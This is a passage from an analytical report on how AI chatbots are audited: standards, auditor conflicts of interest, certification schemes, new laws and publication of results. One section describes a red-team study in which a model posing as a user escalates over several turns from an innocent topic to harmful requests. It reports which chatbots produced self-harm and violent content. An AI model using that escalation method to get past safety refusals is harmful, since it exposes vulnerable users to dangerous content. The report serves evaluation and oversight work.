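The other candidate is ISO/IEC 42119-8, the testing standard that Singapore proposed. Enterprise Singapore expects it to make results easier to reproduce and compare. Its published summary lists definitions, requirements, and guidance on interpreting and documenting results. The summary doesn't mention a common set of questions or a pass mark, so two auditors could follow the standard and still ask quite different questions.

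In June 2026 ISO listed ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 as an approved work item at stage 20.00, which is early in the process. The project began on 12 September 2025, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*. ISO listed it as a Technical Specification, a type of document it uses for subjects that are still developing. A Technical Specification ranks below a full International Standard, although the Singapore announcement calls this one a new international standard. One of the standards it builds on, ISO/IEC 23282 on evaluating language-processing systems, was still a draft at the time.

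ISO/IEC 42119-8 will cover only systems that take text and produce text. It would not cover an audit of a telephone voicebot, and it probably would not cover tests of whether an agent actually cancelled a booking. Until ISO publishes the specification, a firm that offers an audit to it must be working from a draft, and the operator should ask which one.

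## Can an auditor paid by the operator be trusted?

A standard such as ISO/IEC 42119-8 may eventually settle how auditors test a chatbot, but the operator will still usually choose and pay the auditor. This matters more when readers can't check a finding themselves. Anyone can click on a chatbot's links to confirm that 12 of them are dead, but if the auditor reports that the chatbot's advice is "adequate", readers have to rely on the auditor's judgement. The operator has an interest in that judgement and decides on the auditor's contract for next year.

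### How payment can bend a result

The simplest way for a client to get a good result is to choose an easy scope, as Alder Row could have done by leaving out Polish. A client can do this without intending to hide anything. An airline has a strong reason to look for answers that promise refunds customers aren't owed, because those cost it money. It has less reason to look for answers that wrongly deny refunds, since many customers will believe the chatbot and never complain. An audit that covers only the wrongly promised refunds can be accurate and still miss the errors that harm customers most.

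An auditor who hopes to please the client can also be lenient within the agreed scope, by passing doubtful answers without writing anything false. Alder Row's chatbot gave 3 clearly wrong answers to 450 English questions, against a limit of 2%. Suppose another 10 answers were borderline, for example "usually within 20 working days" where the policy has no "usually". The failure rate would be 0.7% if the auditor passed all 10, but 2.9%, over the limit, if the auditor failed them all.

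An auditor's main reason to please a client is the prospect of repeat work. As an invented example, suppose an auditor charges £30,000 a year and a satisfied client has an 80% chance of renewing each year. The expected number of future audits is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. If a harsh report cuts the chance of the next renewal to 50%, and later renewals stay at 80%, the expected number falls to 0.5 × (1 + 4), or 2.5, a loss of 1.5 audits worth £45,000. If a scandal over a softened report would cost the firm £500,000, the auditor gains on average by softening it if the chance of discovery is below 9%. The auditor's size therefore matters, because a large firm with a valuable name has more to lose from a scandal, while a small one may not survive without its biggest client.

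According to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, many organisations that assess AI companies' models are small, which leaves them vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies they evaluate. Not all are in this position. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood, an AI safety research group, writes that losing its official relationships with developers would be a pity but would not threaten its existence. A buyer could learn a lot by asking an auditor what share of its income comes from the client.

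An auditor that also sells repairs gains by finding many faults before the repair, including trivial ones, and by finding afterwards that its own work succeeded. Its first report can therefore be too harsh and its second too lenient, and an operator who compares the two will then overestimate the improvement.

An auditor can also have a stake in the test itself. A firm that sells a testing tool has little reason to look for faults that the tool misses. This kind of bias can also arise without a commercial motive. SoftServe's comparison of extraction methods probably favoured the method used to produce its reference answers, and it would have been just as biased if the firm had worked for free.

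### What the operator's cooperation buys

For many operators, the realistic alternative to hiring an outside auditor is to test the system themselves, and an internal team has even more reason to be lenient with a chatbot that its colleagues built. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* adopts third-party assessment because it minimises conflicts of interest and makes an impartial result more likely. These advantages are relative to internal testing, and the outside auditor's fee may still have an effect.

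A commissioned auditor can also see things that an uninvited one can't. With access to the instructions, logs and retrieved passages, the auditor can trace a wrong deadline to a table that the search cut in half, instead of only reporting that the deadline was wrong. The operator can provide a staging copy for thousands of hostile prompts, confirm which version is live, and lend its own experts to write the correct answers, as Changi General Hospital did for about 100 patient reports that no outsider could have obtained legally.

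Many systems, including most of those in the Singapore pilot, serve an organisation's own staff, so nobody outside could test them without an invitation.

The operator is also the one who can repair the fault, and it is plausibly more likely to act on a report it has paid for, from people who can explain the cause. But there is little evidence on how often operators act on such reports. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation did not collect the pilot's test results, so they could not count the repairs.

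### Testing without the operator

Anyone can open an account with a public chatbot and ask it questions. At McGill University, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) did this on a large scale, testing ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI for the kinds of harmful content listed in Bill C-34, a Canadian online safety bill that the government introduced on 10 June 2026. *Online Harms AI Audit* covered six of the bill's seven categories, including incitement to violence, the bullying of children and content that encourages children to self-harm. It left out child sexual abuse material because of that material's legal status.

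The team wrote ten harmful requests and tried each in English and French, up to three times per system. An open-source language model played a determined user, starting with an innocent topic and working towards the harmful request over several turns. A judge model checked whether each reply was a refusal and, if not, rated how convincing and how specific it was from 1 to 5. An attack counted as successful if any reply scored at least 4 on both. The judge came from a company whose products were not in the audit, so no company's model scored its own product. Human editors also read scored conversations to check that errors were infrequent.

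Of 420 attacks, 145 succeeded, or 35%. The overall rate matters less than the differences between systems:

| Product | Success rate through the API | Success rate in the public chat window |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Claude | 2% (the Haiku model) | Refused reliably |
| Meta AI | No public API at the time | 5% |

These differences are too large to come from chance or a few scoring errors, even though each percentage is based on only about 60 attacks. The more detailed results are much less certain. For example, Gemini's app produced usable self-harm content in 2 of 6 attempts at one request. This proves that the failure can happen, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 78%.

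A company that sells chatbots would be unlikely to commission this comparison, because clients rarely pay for a study that could rank their product below a rival's. The McGill team also chose the harms from a bill, so the companies had no say in the scope.

The ChatGPT result shows the lack of access most clearly. The chat window looked safer than the API, but Steel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether OpenAI's extra filters, a different model or both caused the gap. The chat window mostly used GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes GPT-5.5, whereas the team had tested GPT-5.3-chat through the API. OpenAI could have settled this by running the same model with and without the filters. The team also reached the APIs through a broker, OpenRouter, which may have sent some requests to other hosts. In Meta's case, the team saw a filter block requests before the model could answer, but had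 no way to test the model without the filter.

The audit didn't measure needless refusals. Steel and colleagues defend this by pointing out that a chatbot that refuses too much loses users to competitors, while harming someone rarely loses it a customer. The choice is reasonable for a study of online harm, but an operator would still want to know how many fair questions Meta's filter blocks, because the team calls the filter blunt.

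Auditors with no client can still have interests and a point of view. The McGill brief argues for legislation, and one of its authors had already written in favour of bringing chatbots under the bill. The team also used Claude, which it was testing, to help with coding and drafting. It disclosed this and checked the work, and Claude did not score the replies. Neither the advocacy nor the use of Claude gives much reason to doubt the main result.

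Ordinary operators are also unlikely to get this kind of audit. Researchers have good reasons to run unpaid tests on products with hundreds of millions of users, but hardly any to test a housing association's repairs chatbot. Alder Row's options are probably to pay an auditor, use its own staff or go without an audit.

### AIUC-1

In 2025, the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. It has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Some controls cover the agent's behaviour, such as whether it invents facts or calls a tool without authority, while others cover the organisation, such as whether someone has approved the system and planned for its failure.

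*What is AIUC-1* (2026), by Schellman, the first firm that AIUC authorised as an auditor, describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks. The client and the auditor first agree which agents to assess. AIUC's team then looks for gaps in the client's policies, documents and safeguards, and helps the client close them, including with technical changes. Next, AIUC attacks the agent with hostile scenarios and tests for hallucinations, data leaks, harmful output and unsafe tool use. The accredited auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. AIUC issues the certificate, repeats the technical tests every quarter, and requires a new audit every year.

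Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation, adds that the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, which is far more access than the McGill team had. The list of tests covers epistemic behaviour less fully, since Schellman's description mentions hallucinations but not calibration or sycophancy.

The split of roles looks like this:

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
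| Writing and updating the standard | AIUC, with contributions from outside organisations |
| Choosing which agent to certify | The client |
| Helping the client to close gaps | AIUC |
| Attacking the agent and running the quarterly retests | AIUC |
| Reviewing policies, code, configuration and logs | An accredited auditor, chosen by the client |
| Accrediting the auditors | AIUC |
| Issuing the certificate | AIUC |
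| Selling insurance for the agent | AIUC |

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser considers this chain of roles the scheme's most serious problem. He compares it to credit rating agencies taking fees from the companies they rated, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. He also notes that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the client decides what counts as one, and that auditors compete for repeat business. Schellman and Sensiba now also compete with the British Standards Institution, which sells the audit of operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

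Zeltser reports that AIUC's founders answer this concern by pointing to the insurance AIUC sells on the agents it certifies, because a careless certificate could cost it money when an agent causes a loss. This is a real difference from rating agencies, which had no comparable stake in the debts they rated, but how much it helps depends on the sums. If a certificate brings in £50,000 in fees and premiums, AIUC gains by certifying an agent with an unrepaired fault as long as the fault adds less than £50,000 to expected claims. The incentive is weaker still if another insurer bears part of the loss, or if the client buys a certificate but no cover.

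Insurance also gives a certifier more reason to look for faults that lead to claims than for those that don't. A customer who misses a refund because the system gave the wrong deadline may never find out, and then nobody makes a claim. The insurer with the road-safety chatbot expected almost no extra claims from bad advice, so a certifier concerned only with claims would have had little reason to worry about that chatbot's hallucinations.

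AIUC's help with closing gaps is harder to judge. It makes agents safer before customers use them, which is one of the best things an audit can do. But AIUC also writes the standard and runs the tests, so a client could end up with fixes that work better in AIUC's test scenarios than in real use. AIUC could limit this by testing with scenarios that the team advising the client has never seen.

Schellman describes itself as an assessor only, not a consultant or adviser. Yet its announcement of its partnership with AIUC (Schellman, 2026) lists "certification guidance" among its services. This may only mean explaining the process. Sensiba goes a little further and tells clients that they will work with the auditor to gather evidence and identify gaps. Auditors ordinarily point out missing controls, but designing a control and then approving it goes beyond ordinary audit work, so a buyer should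 ask whether the auditor helped design any of the controls it approved.

UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, was the first company of its kind to get the AIUC-1 certificate. According to UiPath's *AIUC-1 certification*, Schellman audited its policies and technical controls, and outside evaluators tested three products (Agents, Autopilot and IXP, which extracts data from documents) in more than 2,000 scenarios. Tests continue every quarter. UiPath also says that it is a "Founding Technical Contributor" to AIUC-1, so it helped shape the standard that its products met. It says that Schellman audits it for ISO/IEC 42001 as well, so the auditor has an interest in keeping two contracts with UiPath.

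These ties are not evidence that anyone went easy on UiPath. Standards bodies often involve the companies that will use a standard, because those companies know the technology. A bigger problem is that UiPath's announcements give the number of scenarios but not how many the agents failed, how serious the failures were or what score was needed to pass. Without these figures, a buyer can't tell a nearly perfect result from one that barely met the standard.

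UiPath's customers also build their own agents on its platform, with their own instructions, data and tools. A bank that uses UiPath to process loan documents therefore runs a different system from the products AIUC tested. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows an audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He also suggests checking the tests behind the safety and society controls, where documents alone can satisfy some requirements.

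### Accreditation in Singapore

Singapore instead checks the testing firm. Firms that sell technical testing of generative AI applications can apply for a free 12-month accreditation under the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*. The first accreditations came on 14 October 2026.

The foundation assesses five things. It compares the tests a firm claims to perform with guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit. It also checks the firm's track record and commitment to doing business in Singapore, its finances, whether it has enough staff and capacity for the work, and whether its declared business matches what it can actually do. The criteria published before the launch did not include independence from the client or a conflict-of-interest policy. A firm could therefore meet all five and still sell a client both the testing and the fixes. The check on finances may help a little,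 since a financially secure firm can better afford to lose a client.

The foundation also has some reason to accredit plenty of firms, because its programme introduces accredited firms to possible customers and exists partly to help the industry grow. The most obvious pressure is absent, though, because the foundation charges no fee and so loses no income when it rejects an applicant.

According to AI Verify Foundation, accreditation means that a firm has shown it can carry out assessments within a documented scope, but it doesn't guarantee that a system the firm has tested is safe. The scope excludes new risks, differences between deployments, problems with connected outside systems and changes after the test. The organisation that buys the test remains responsible for deciding which risks to accept.

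A firm whose accreditation covers hostile prompts may have no proven skill in measuring calibration. An operator can't tell this from the word "accredited" on the firm's website, and should therefore ask to see the documented scope of the accreditation.

### The law in California and Illinois

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. The more demanding one is AB 1405 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. Registered auditors must describe their procedures and the basis for any claims about their accuracy, though they may redact trade secrets. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving notice and a chance to respond.

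The rules on independence address several of the conflicts described above:

- The auditor must have no financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable payment for the audit does not count as such an interest by itself.
- The auditor may not evaluate its own work, including any system, process or control that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client.
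- People working on the audit may not seek or accept a job with the client while it is under way.
- The auditor may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after an audit. The final version has no such waiting period. It also lets the client choose the auditor and sets no limit on repeat work.

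The law requires auditors to describe reasonable remedies for the faults they find, where appropriate. An auditor can recommend a repair, but an auditor that builds the repair could not then audit it. If AIUC's certification counted as a covered audit, AIUC's help with technical changes might conflict with this rule, depending on how much of the work it did itself.

The law treats licensed accountants and accounting firms as meeting its independence rules if they follow their own professional standards, including the code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). This avoids making them follow two similar sets of rules, but it leaves much of the enforcement to the state's accountancy board.

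AB 1405 probably won't cover most behavioural audits of ordinary chatbots. It covers only audits that assess internal controls, processes or systems "necessary for compliance with state law". If an airline in California hires someone to check its chatbot's baggage answers for its own purposes, the auditor probably won't need to register.

The other law, SB 813, does not require anyone to hire an auditor as a condition of developing or using AI (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote it. The Government Operations Agency then has until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organisations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI. These organisations may accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, but the payment may not depend on the result.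 They must also be free from the assessed company's control and report each year on relevant changes to their funding.

The ban on payment by results removes the most direct conflict of interest, but the auditor still hopes to be hired again. The ban doesn't affect that incentive because the client can decide not to rehire the auditor without writing anything into the contract.

Under SB 813, if someone claims in a lawsuit that an AI system caused harm, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is relevant but not conclusive. A California court may therefore have to decide how much weight to give a clean audit, which gives companies another reason to want a favourable report.

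Illinois also requires audits, but the requirement applies to large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, and not to ordinary operators.

### The argument over independence

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US advocacy group, doubts that independence is enough. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), CDT accepts that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise. But people disagree about which risks matter most, and it is still hard to build a test that reliably measures what the assessor intends, so an honest auditor can still produce a bad result.

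CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, and stricter rules about who may pay the auditor would not have fixed that.

Avani Desai puts more weight on the auditor. She is chief executive of Schellman, which sells AI assurance and audits clients for AIUC-1, so stricter requirements for auditors could bring her firm business. Her Fortune commentary, *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), discusses the voluntary accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The accord calls for outside auditors or evaluators but doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts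 of interest. Two companies could therefore both comply with reviews of very different quality.

Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, and independent review of the auditors' own work. She also argues that evaluators who helped design the controls under review deserve scrutiny. That is a fair test, and it applies to AIUC, which helps clients improve their safeguards before testing them. Yet she calls a new joint offering from AIUC and the AICPA a promising step without raising this issue. The AICPA also writes the code of conduct that accountants will rely on under California's law. None of this makes her proposals wrong, and much of what she proposes resembles what AB 1405 already requires.

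CDT's concern is probably more pressing for an ordinary operator. A chatbot's owner can choose an impartial auditor and still learn little if the questions are too easy or the auditor doesn't test the right language. But the two problems are connected, because an auditor who fears losing the client is less likely to object to an easy scope.

Nobody appears to have measured how much payment by the operator changes the results of AI audits. Researchers could do so by planting the same faults in several copies of a chatbot, then having the operator choose and pay half of the auditors and a foundation choose and pay the rest. If the operator's auditors reported fewer faults or described them more mildly, the difference would be an estimate of the bias.

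Until someone does this, an operator that wants others to believe its audit can reduce the conflicts in the contract:

| Conflict | What the contract can require |
|---|---|
| The operator chooses an easy scope | The report lists any test that the auditor proposed and the operator refused |
| A harsh report could cost the auditor its next contract | A fixed fee for three years of audits, after which a different firm takes over |
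| The auditor would profit from the repair | One firm does the repair and another does the retest |
| The auditor passes borderline answers | A second reviewer from another firm marks them without seeing the first verdict |
| The auditor's own test may miss faults | Someone outside the auditor's team plants known faults, and the report gives the share that the auditor found |

The second reviewer is probably the best value. At Alder Row, a reviewer could mark the 10 borderline answers in an hour, and those marks could change the English result from a pass to a fail. The reviewer should also mark a random sample of the answers that the auditor passed without hesitation, in case the auditor should have treated some of them as borderline. By the rule of three, this sample would need at least 150 answers, all correctly passed, to show that the share of wrongly passed answers is within Alder Row's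 2% limit.

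## Who should see the results?

A contract can require the auditor to list every test that the operator refused, but this list protects only the people who can read the report. By default, the contract lets only the operator and the auditor see the results. In the Singapore hospital case, AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* explains how SoftServe tested the colonoscopy summariser, but the scores remain "confidential to the deployer and tester". Without the scores, another hospital can't judge whether a similar system would be accurate enough for its own patients.

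Keeping the results confidential makes sense while the operator is still repairing a fault, but it is harder to defend once the operator starts telling customers that the audit went well.

### Forms of disclosure

An operator can choose how much to disclose and to whom:

| Form | What readers get | What they can check | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | Method, results and examples of failures | Whether the tests support the conclusion | Anything the operator has blacked out |
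| Report for named readers | The same, under a confidentiality agreement | The same, but they can't discuss it with outsiders | Users see nothing at all |
| Public summary | Scope and main results | Whether the operator's advertising matches the results | Individual failures and borderline decisions |
| Certificate | The product, the standard and a date | Whether the certificate is genuine and current | How many tests the system failed, and how badly |
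| Register entry | The fact that a system or an audit exists | Whether a particular system is on the list | Usually the results |

A register leaves out any system that isn't reported to it. A state audit criticised New York City for relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest list had a record number of tools. The increase could reflect better reporting or just more tools, and a resident who can't find a system on the list still doesn't know whether the city uses it.

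An operator can also combine these forms. It might publish a summary, show the full report to its insurer and give a regulator the parts it blacked out for everyone else.

### The case for publishing, and the costs

A system's users have the most to gain from published results. A tenant who knows that Alder Row's chatbot often gets deadlines wrong in Polish can phone the office instead. Other operators can learn from the details, such as the table of deadlines that Alder Row's search had cut in half. *Enable AI auditing*, part of a technical standard for government agencies from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, adds that publishing audit results supports public accountability and trust.

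Publishing an audit may also push a company to fix its system. The best-known evidence is *Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini. An earlier audit, Gender Shades, had named Microsoft, IBM and Face++ and published how often their software misjudged the gender of faces. When Raji and Buolamwini tested newer versions, error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points at all three companies. Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had not tested, misclassified 31% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women.

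One would expect that pattern if publicity worked, but nobody assigned the companies to the two groups at random. The three named companies might have improved anyway, and they knew which kind of test to prepare for. They were also well known, and the story got a lot of press. A housing association with a faulty chatbot would probably feel less pressure.

The usual objections to publishing are trade secrets, personal data, help to attackers, liability in court, and the risk that operators will stop commissioning audits. Redaction deals with much of the first three objections. The auditor can leave out the system's instructions, remove names from sample conversations, and report that 50 of 1,000 hostile prompts worked without the report printing those prompts. Security researchers often give a software maker about 90 days to repair a fault before they publish the details, and an auditor could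 do the same.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to publish audits of their compliance, has rules for this kind of redaction. A platform may remove information that could reveal confidential material, weaken the service's security, undermine public security or harm users, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the Act. The European Commission wants platforms to black out the text visibly so that readers can tell something is missing. It also treats redactions as exceptions, each of which the platform must justify. To count as confidential, information must be known to only a few people, its disclosure must be liable to cause serious harm, and the interest at stake must deserve protection. An operator that merely wants to avoid embarrassment would probably fail the last condition.

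Liability is harder to deal with, because the damaging information is the result itself. Suppose an auditor finds that an airline's chatbot gives the wrong refund deadline in 12 of 500 answers. The airline can black out customers' names and the chatbot's instructions, but readers need the count, and a customer's lawyer would want it too. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care. If an airline received an audit report and ignored it, the report would be strong evidence that the airline had not taken reasonable care. If the airline had repaired the fault within a week, the same report might help its defence.

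### When privilege might cover a report

Operators who fear a lawsuit sometimes ask their lawyers to commission the audit. In the US and many other countries, legal privilege lets a client withhold some confidential communications with a lawyer, mainly those made to get legal advice, from the court and the other side. Some countries also protect documents that a party prepares because of a lawsuit. The details vary by country.

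Legal privilege is most plausible if a law firm hires the auditor to help answer a legal question, for example whether a chatbot's refund answers breach consumer law, and the auditor reports to that firm. It is much less plausible for a yearly quality check that the operator would have bought anyway and simply copies to a lawyer. In 2020 a US federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, although the bank's lawyers had helped commission it. The bank already had a contract with the security firm for similar work, and the court thought the bank would have needed such a report even without a lawsuit.

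Facts don't become secret by appearing in a privileged report. A court can still ask for the chatbot's logs, and a customer can still produce a screenshot of the wrong answer. An operator that quotes the flattering parts of the report in its advertising may lose the right to withhold the rest.

Privilege can also hinder repairs. To protect it, lawyers may limit who reads the report, so the engineer who maintains the search may never learn why it fails. A sensible compromise is to keep the lawyers' advice separate from a plain list of faults for the engineers, though the operator may have to disclose that list in court.

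### New York's hiring audits

If liability is the main obstacle, a legal duty to publish might seem to remove it. New York City has tried this since July 2023 with Local Law 144, which covers software that screens job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor test it each year for differences by sex and race, and must post a summary on its website. Auditors calculate these differences from data about applicants rather than by questioning a chatbot, but the lessons about publication also apply to chatbot audits.

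The main result is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum and only requires employers to publish the ratio.

Few employers seem to have posted their audit reports. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell students searched for the reports in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, and found them for 18 of 391 employers. The sample leaned towards companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weaker evidence about shops and warehouses.

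The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule people's conclusions. Employers judge this for themselves, so two companies with identical software can have different duties. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The study calls this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer had to publish one.

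Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. At the maximum fine of $1,500 a day, a single violation costs $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. A published ratio below 0.8 would be useful evidence in such a lawsuit, so a lawyer may reasonably think it less risky not to publish. In related interviews, several auditors mentioned clients who had paid for an audit and then not posted it. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, although people in the audit trade thought many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell short. This is consistent with employers publishing mainly good results, but the unpublished audits that could prove it are not available.

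Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, gathered a larger collection of 116 audits up to November 2024 and found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. The difference between the two studies is smaller than it looks, because an audit contains many ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to be counted. If each of 20 independent ratios had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, as in the earlier study, about 37% of audits would have at least one. Still, some employers clearly do publish unflattering results.

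The results they publish are often hard to interpret. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 women and half of the men, which gives an impact ratio of 0.9, and another 50 applicants are of unknown sex. If those 50 were all women the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If they were all women it selected, the ratio would be about 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. They accept that the worst case is unlikely, and when they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure dropped to 28%.

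Some audits contained hardly any information about the employer that posted them. The law lets employers pool data from several users of the same tool, and audits of HireVue's hiring software posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seem to share some results. At least one audit relied on scores from a random-number generator. Some employers overwrote their old audit by posting the new one at the same web address, so only people who had saved a copy could compare the years.

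The city's enforcement was weak as well. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller. The city agency had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The agency relied on complaints from the public, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. DLA Piper advises employers to have outside lawyers carry out a "privileged review" of their existing audits, so compulsory publication may lead some employers to have their published audits checked again in private.

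There is also some evidence that publication discourages employers from using AI hiring tools. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some New York employers avoided the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. Whether that is a loss depends on how fair the people who replaced the software were compared with it, which the law doesn't require anyone to measure.

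The obvious fix is to stop letting employers stay silent. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to send each audit to a public agency that keeps them all in one place. The city could also require a short declaration from any employer that uses screening software but considers itself exempt. If an employer then filed neither, that would mean it either doesn't use screening software or isn't complying.

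### Europe's platform audits

The DSA makes it much clearer who has to publish, because the European Commission designates the platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, each must pay for an independent audit of its compliance every year. It must publish the report within three months of receiving it, along with an account of how it responded, according to *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, Prighter's copy of the law. Anyone can download X's *Independent Audit* (2024), although its cover is marked "CONFIDENTIAL".

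Nineteen companies published their first reports at the end of 2024. Holznagel (2025) read most of them for *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* and found useful facts that the companies might not otherwise have disclosed. For example, Facebook treats 72 hours as a "timely" response to a user's complaint. It counts a user as frequently posting illegal content only after seven violations in a year, and the first penalty is a 24-hour block in the country concerned.

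The same reports show how little some auditors tested. Facebook's auditor, EY, used the company's own definitions as the standard and agreed in its contract not to offer legal interpretations. It drew no conclusion on 14 provisions because the Commission was already investigating Facebook and might have evidence that EY had not seen. EY also declined to give an opinion on how the platforms' algorithms were designed or how they worked. Holznagel argues that the law doesn't let auditors skip a provision just because a regulator is looking at it, and that an outside opinion would be most valuable on these provisions. Readers could make these criticisms only because they had the full text rather than a certificate with EY's name on it.

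Publication did less to make companies follow the auditor's advice. Albert (2025) describes the case of X in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only auditor in the first round to give negative conclusions on how a platform assessed and reduced risks to society. X declined to carry out the recommendations on those risks and said, among other reasons, that the Commission was still investigating and might disagree with FTI. It then hired BDO, which drew no conclusions on the matters under investigation.

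The switch is just what one would fear when the client chooses the auditor, although X had legal reasons for caution and changing auditors is allowed. Outsiders could see it because the reports were public. If both audits had been confidential, they would have known nothing about FTI's findings or the opinions BDO withheld.

Across all platforms, the share of negative opinions fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second, according to Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026), in *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. They see this as measurable improvement in compliance. All three work for KPMG, which audits some of the platforms. The improvement may be real, but the group of platforms also grew between the rounds. The percentages for positive, partly positive and negative opinions also add up to 100% in both years, so they seem to leave out cases where the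 auditor reached no conclusion. If an auditor gives 11 negative opinions out of 100 one year and withholds 5 of those 11 the next, the negative share falls to 6 out of 95, or about 6%, without any change at the platform. Published totals like these should include the withheld opinions.

### When an audit becomes an advertisement

Most operators have no duty to publish audit results, so customers usually hear about an audit through marketing. In January 2021 HireVue announced the results of an audit by ORCAA and presented them as good news about the fairness of its assessments. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read the report and objected that it covered one narrow use of the software. The audit had not examined the facial analysis that had drawn much of the criticism of HireVue. A narrow scope is acceptable, but the announcement gave readers the impression of a much wider one.

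A company can also mislead customers with a number that nobody else can interpret. Pieces Technologies, in Dallas, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which are the same rate written in two ways. After an investigation, the Texas Attorney General concluded in September 2024 that the company's accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. The figures were Pieces's own, but an operator that quotes an outside audit could face the same questions.

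The case ended in an agreement that requires Pieces to explain what its figures mean and how it calculates them, and to disclose known risks of error, according to State AG Report. HIPAA Journal quotes the company as denying any wrongdoing and standing by its hallucination rate, and no court ruled on whether that rate was accurate.

The definitions matter because an error rate this low is hard to check directly. By the rule of three, someone would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1 in 100,000. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, so a sample that large was available. But at two minutes each, reviewing 300,000 would take 10,000 hours. A language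 model could review them faster, but it would make too many mistakes of its own to measure a rate that low.

A hospital would also need to know whether the rate is one severe error per 100,000 summaries or per 100,000 single facts. If a summary contains 50 facts, the second rate means a severe error in one summary in 2,000. It would also matter who decides that an error is "severe", since a narrow enough definition could get almost any product below the limit.

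Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* notes that the agreement lets Pieces have a third party substantiate its figures instead of explaining them. That could be useful if the auditor publishes the definitions. If the auditor only certifies that the figures are correct, hospitals still won't know what they measure.

### A specimen public statement

A public statement can avoid most of these problems in about 200 words. The example below is for Alder Row. Both Alder Row and its auditor, Tarn Testing, are fictional.

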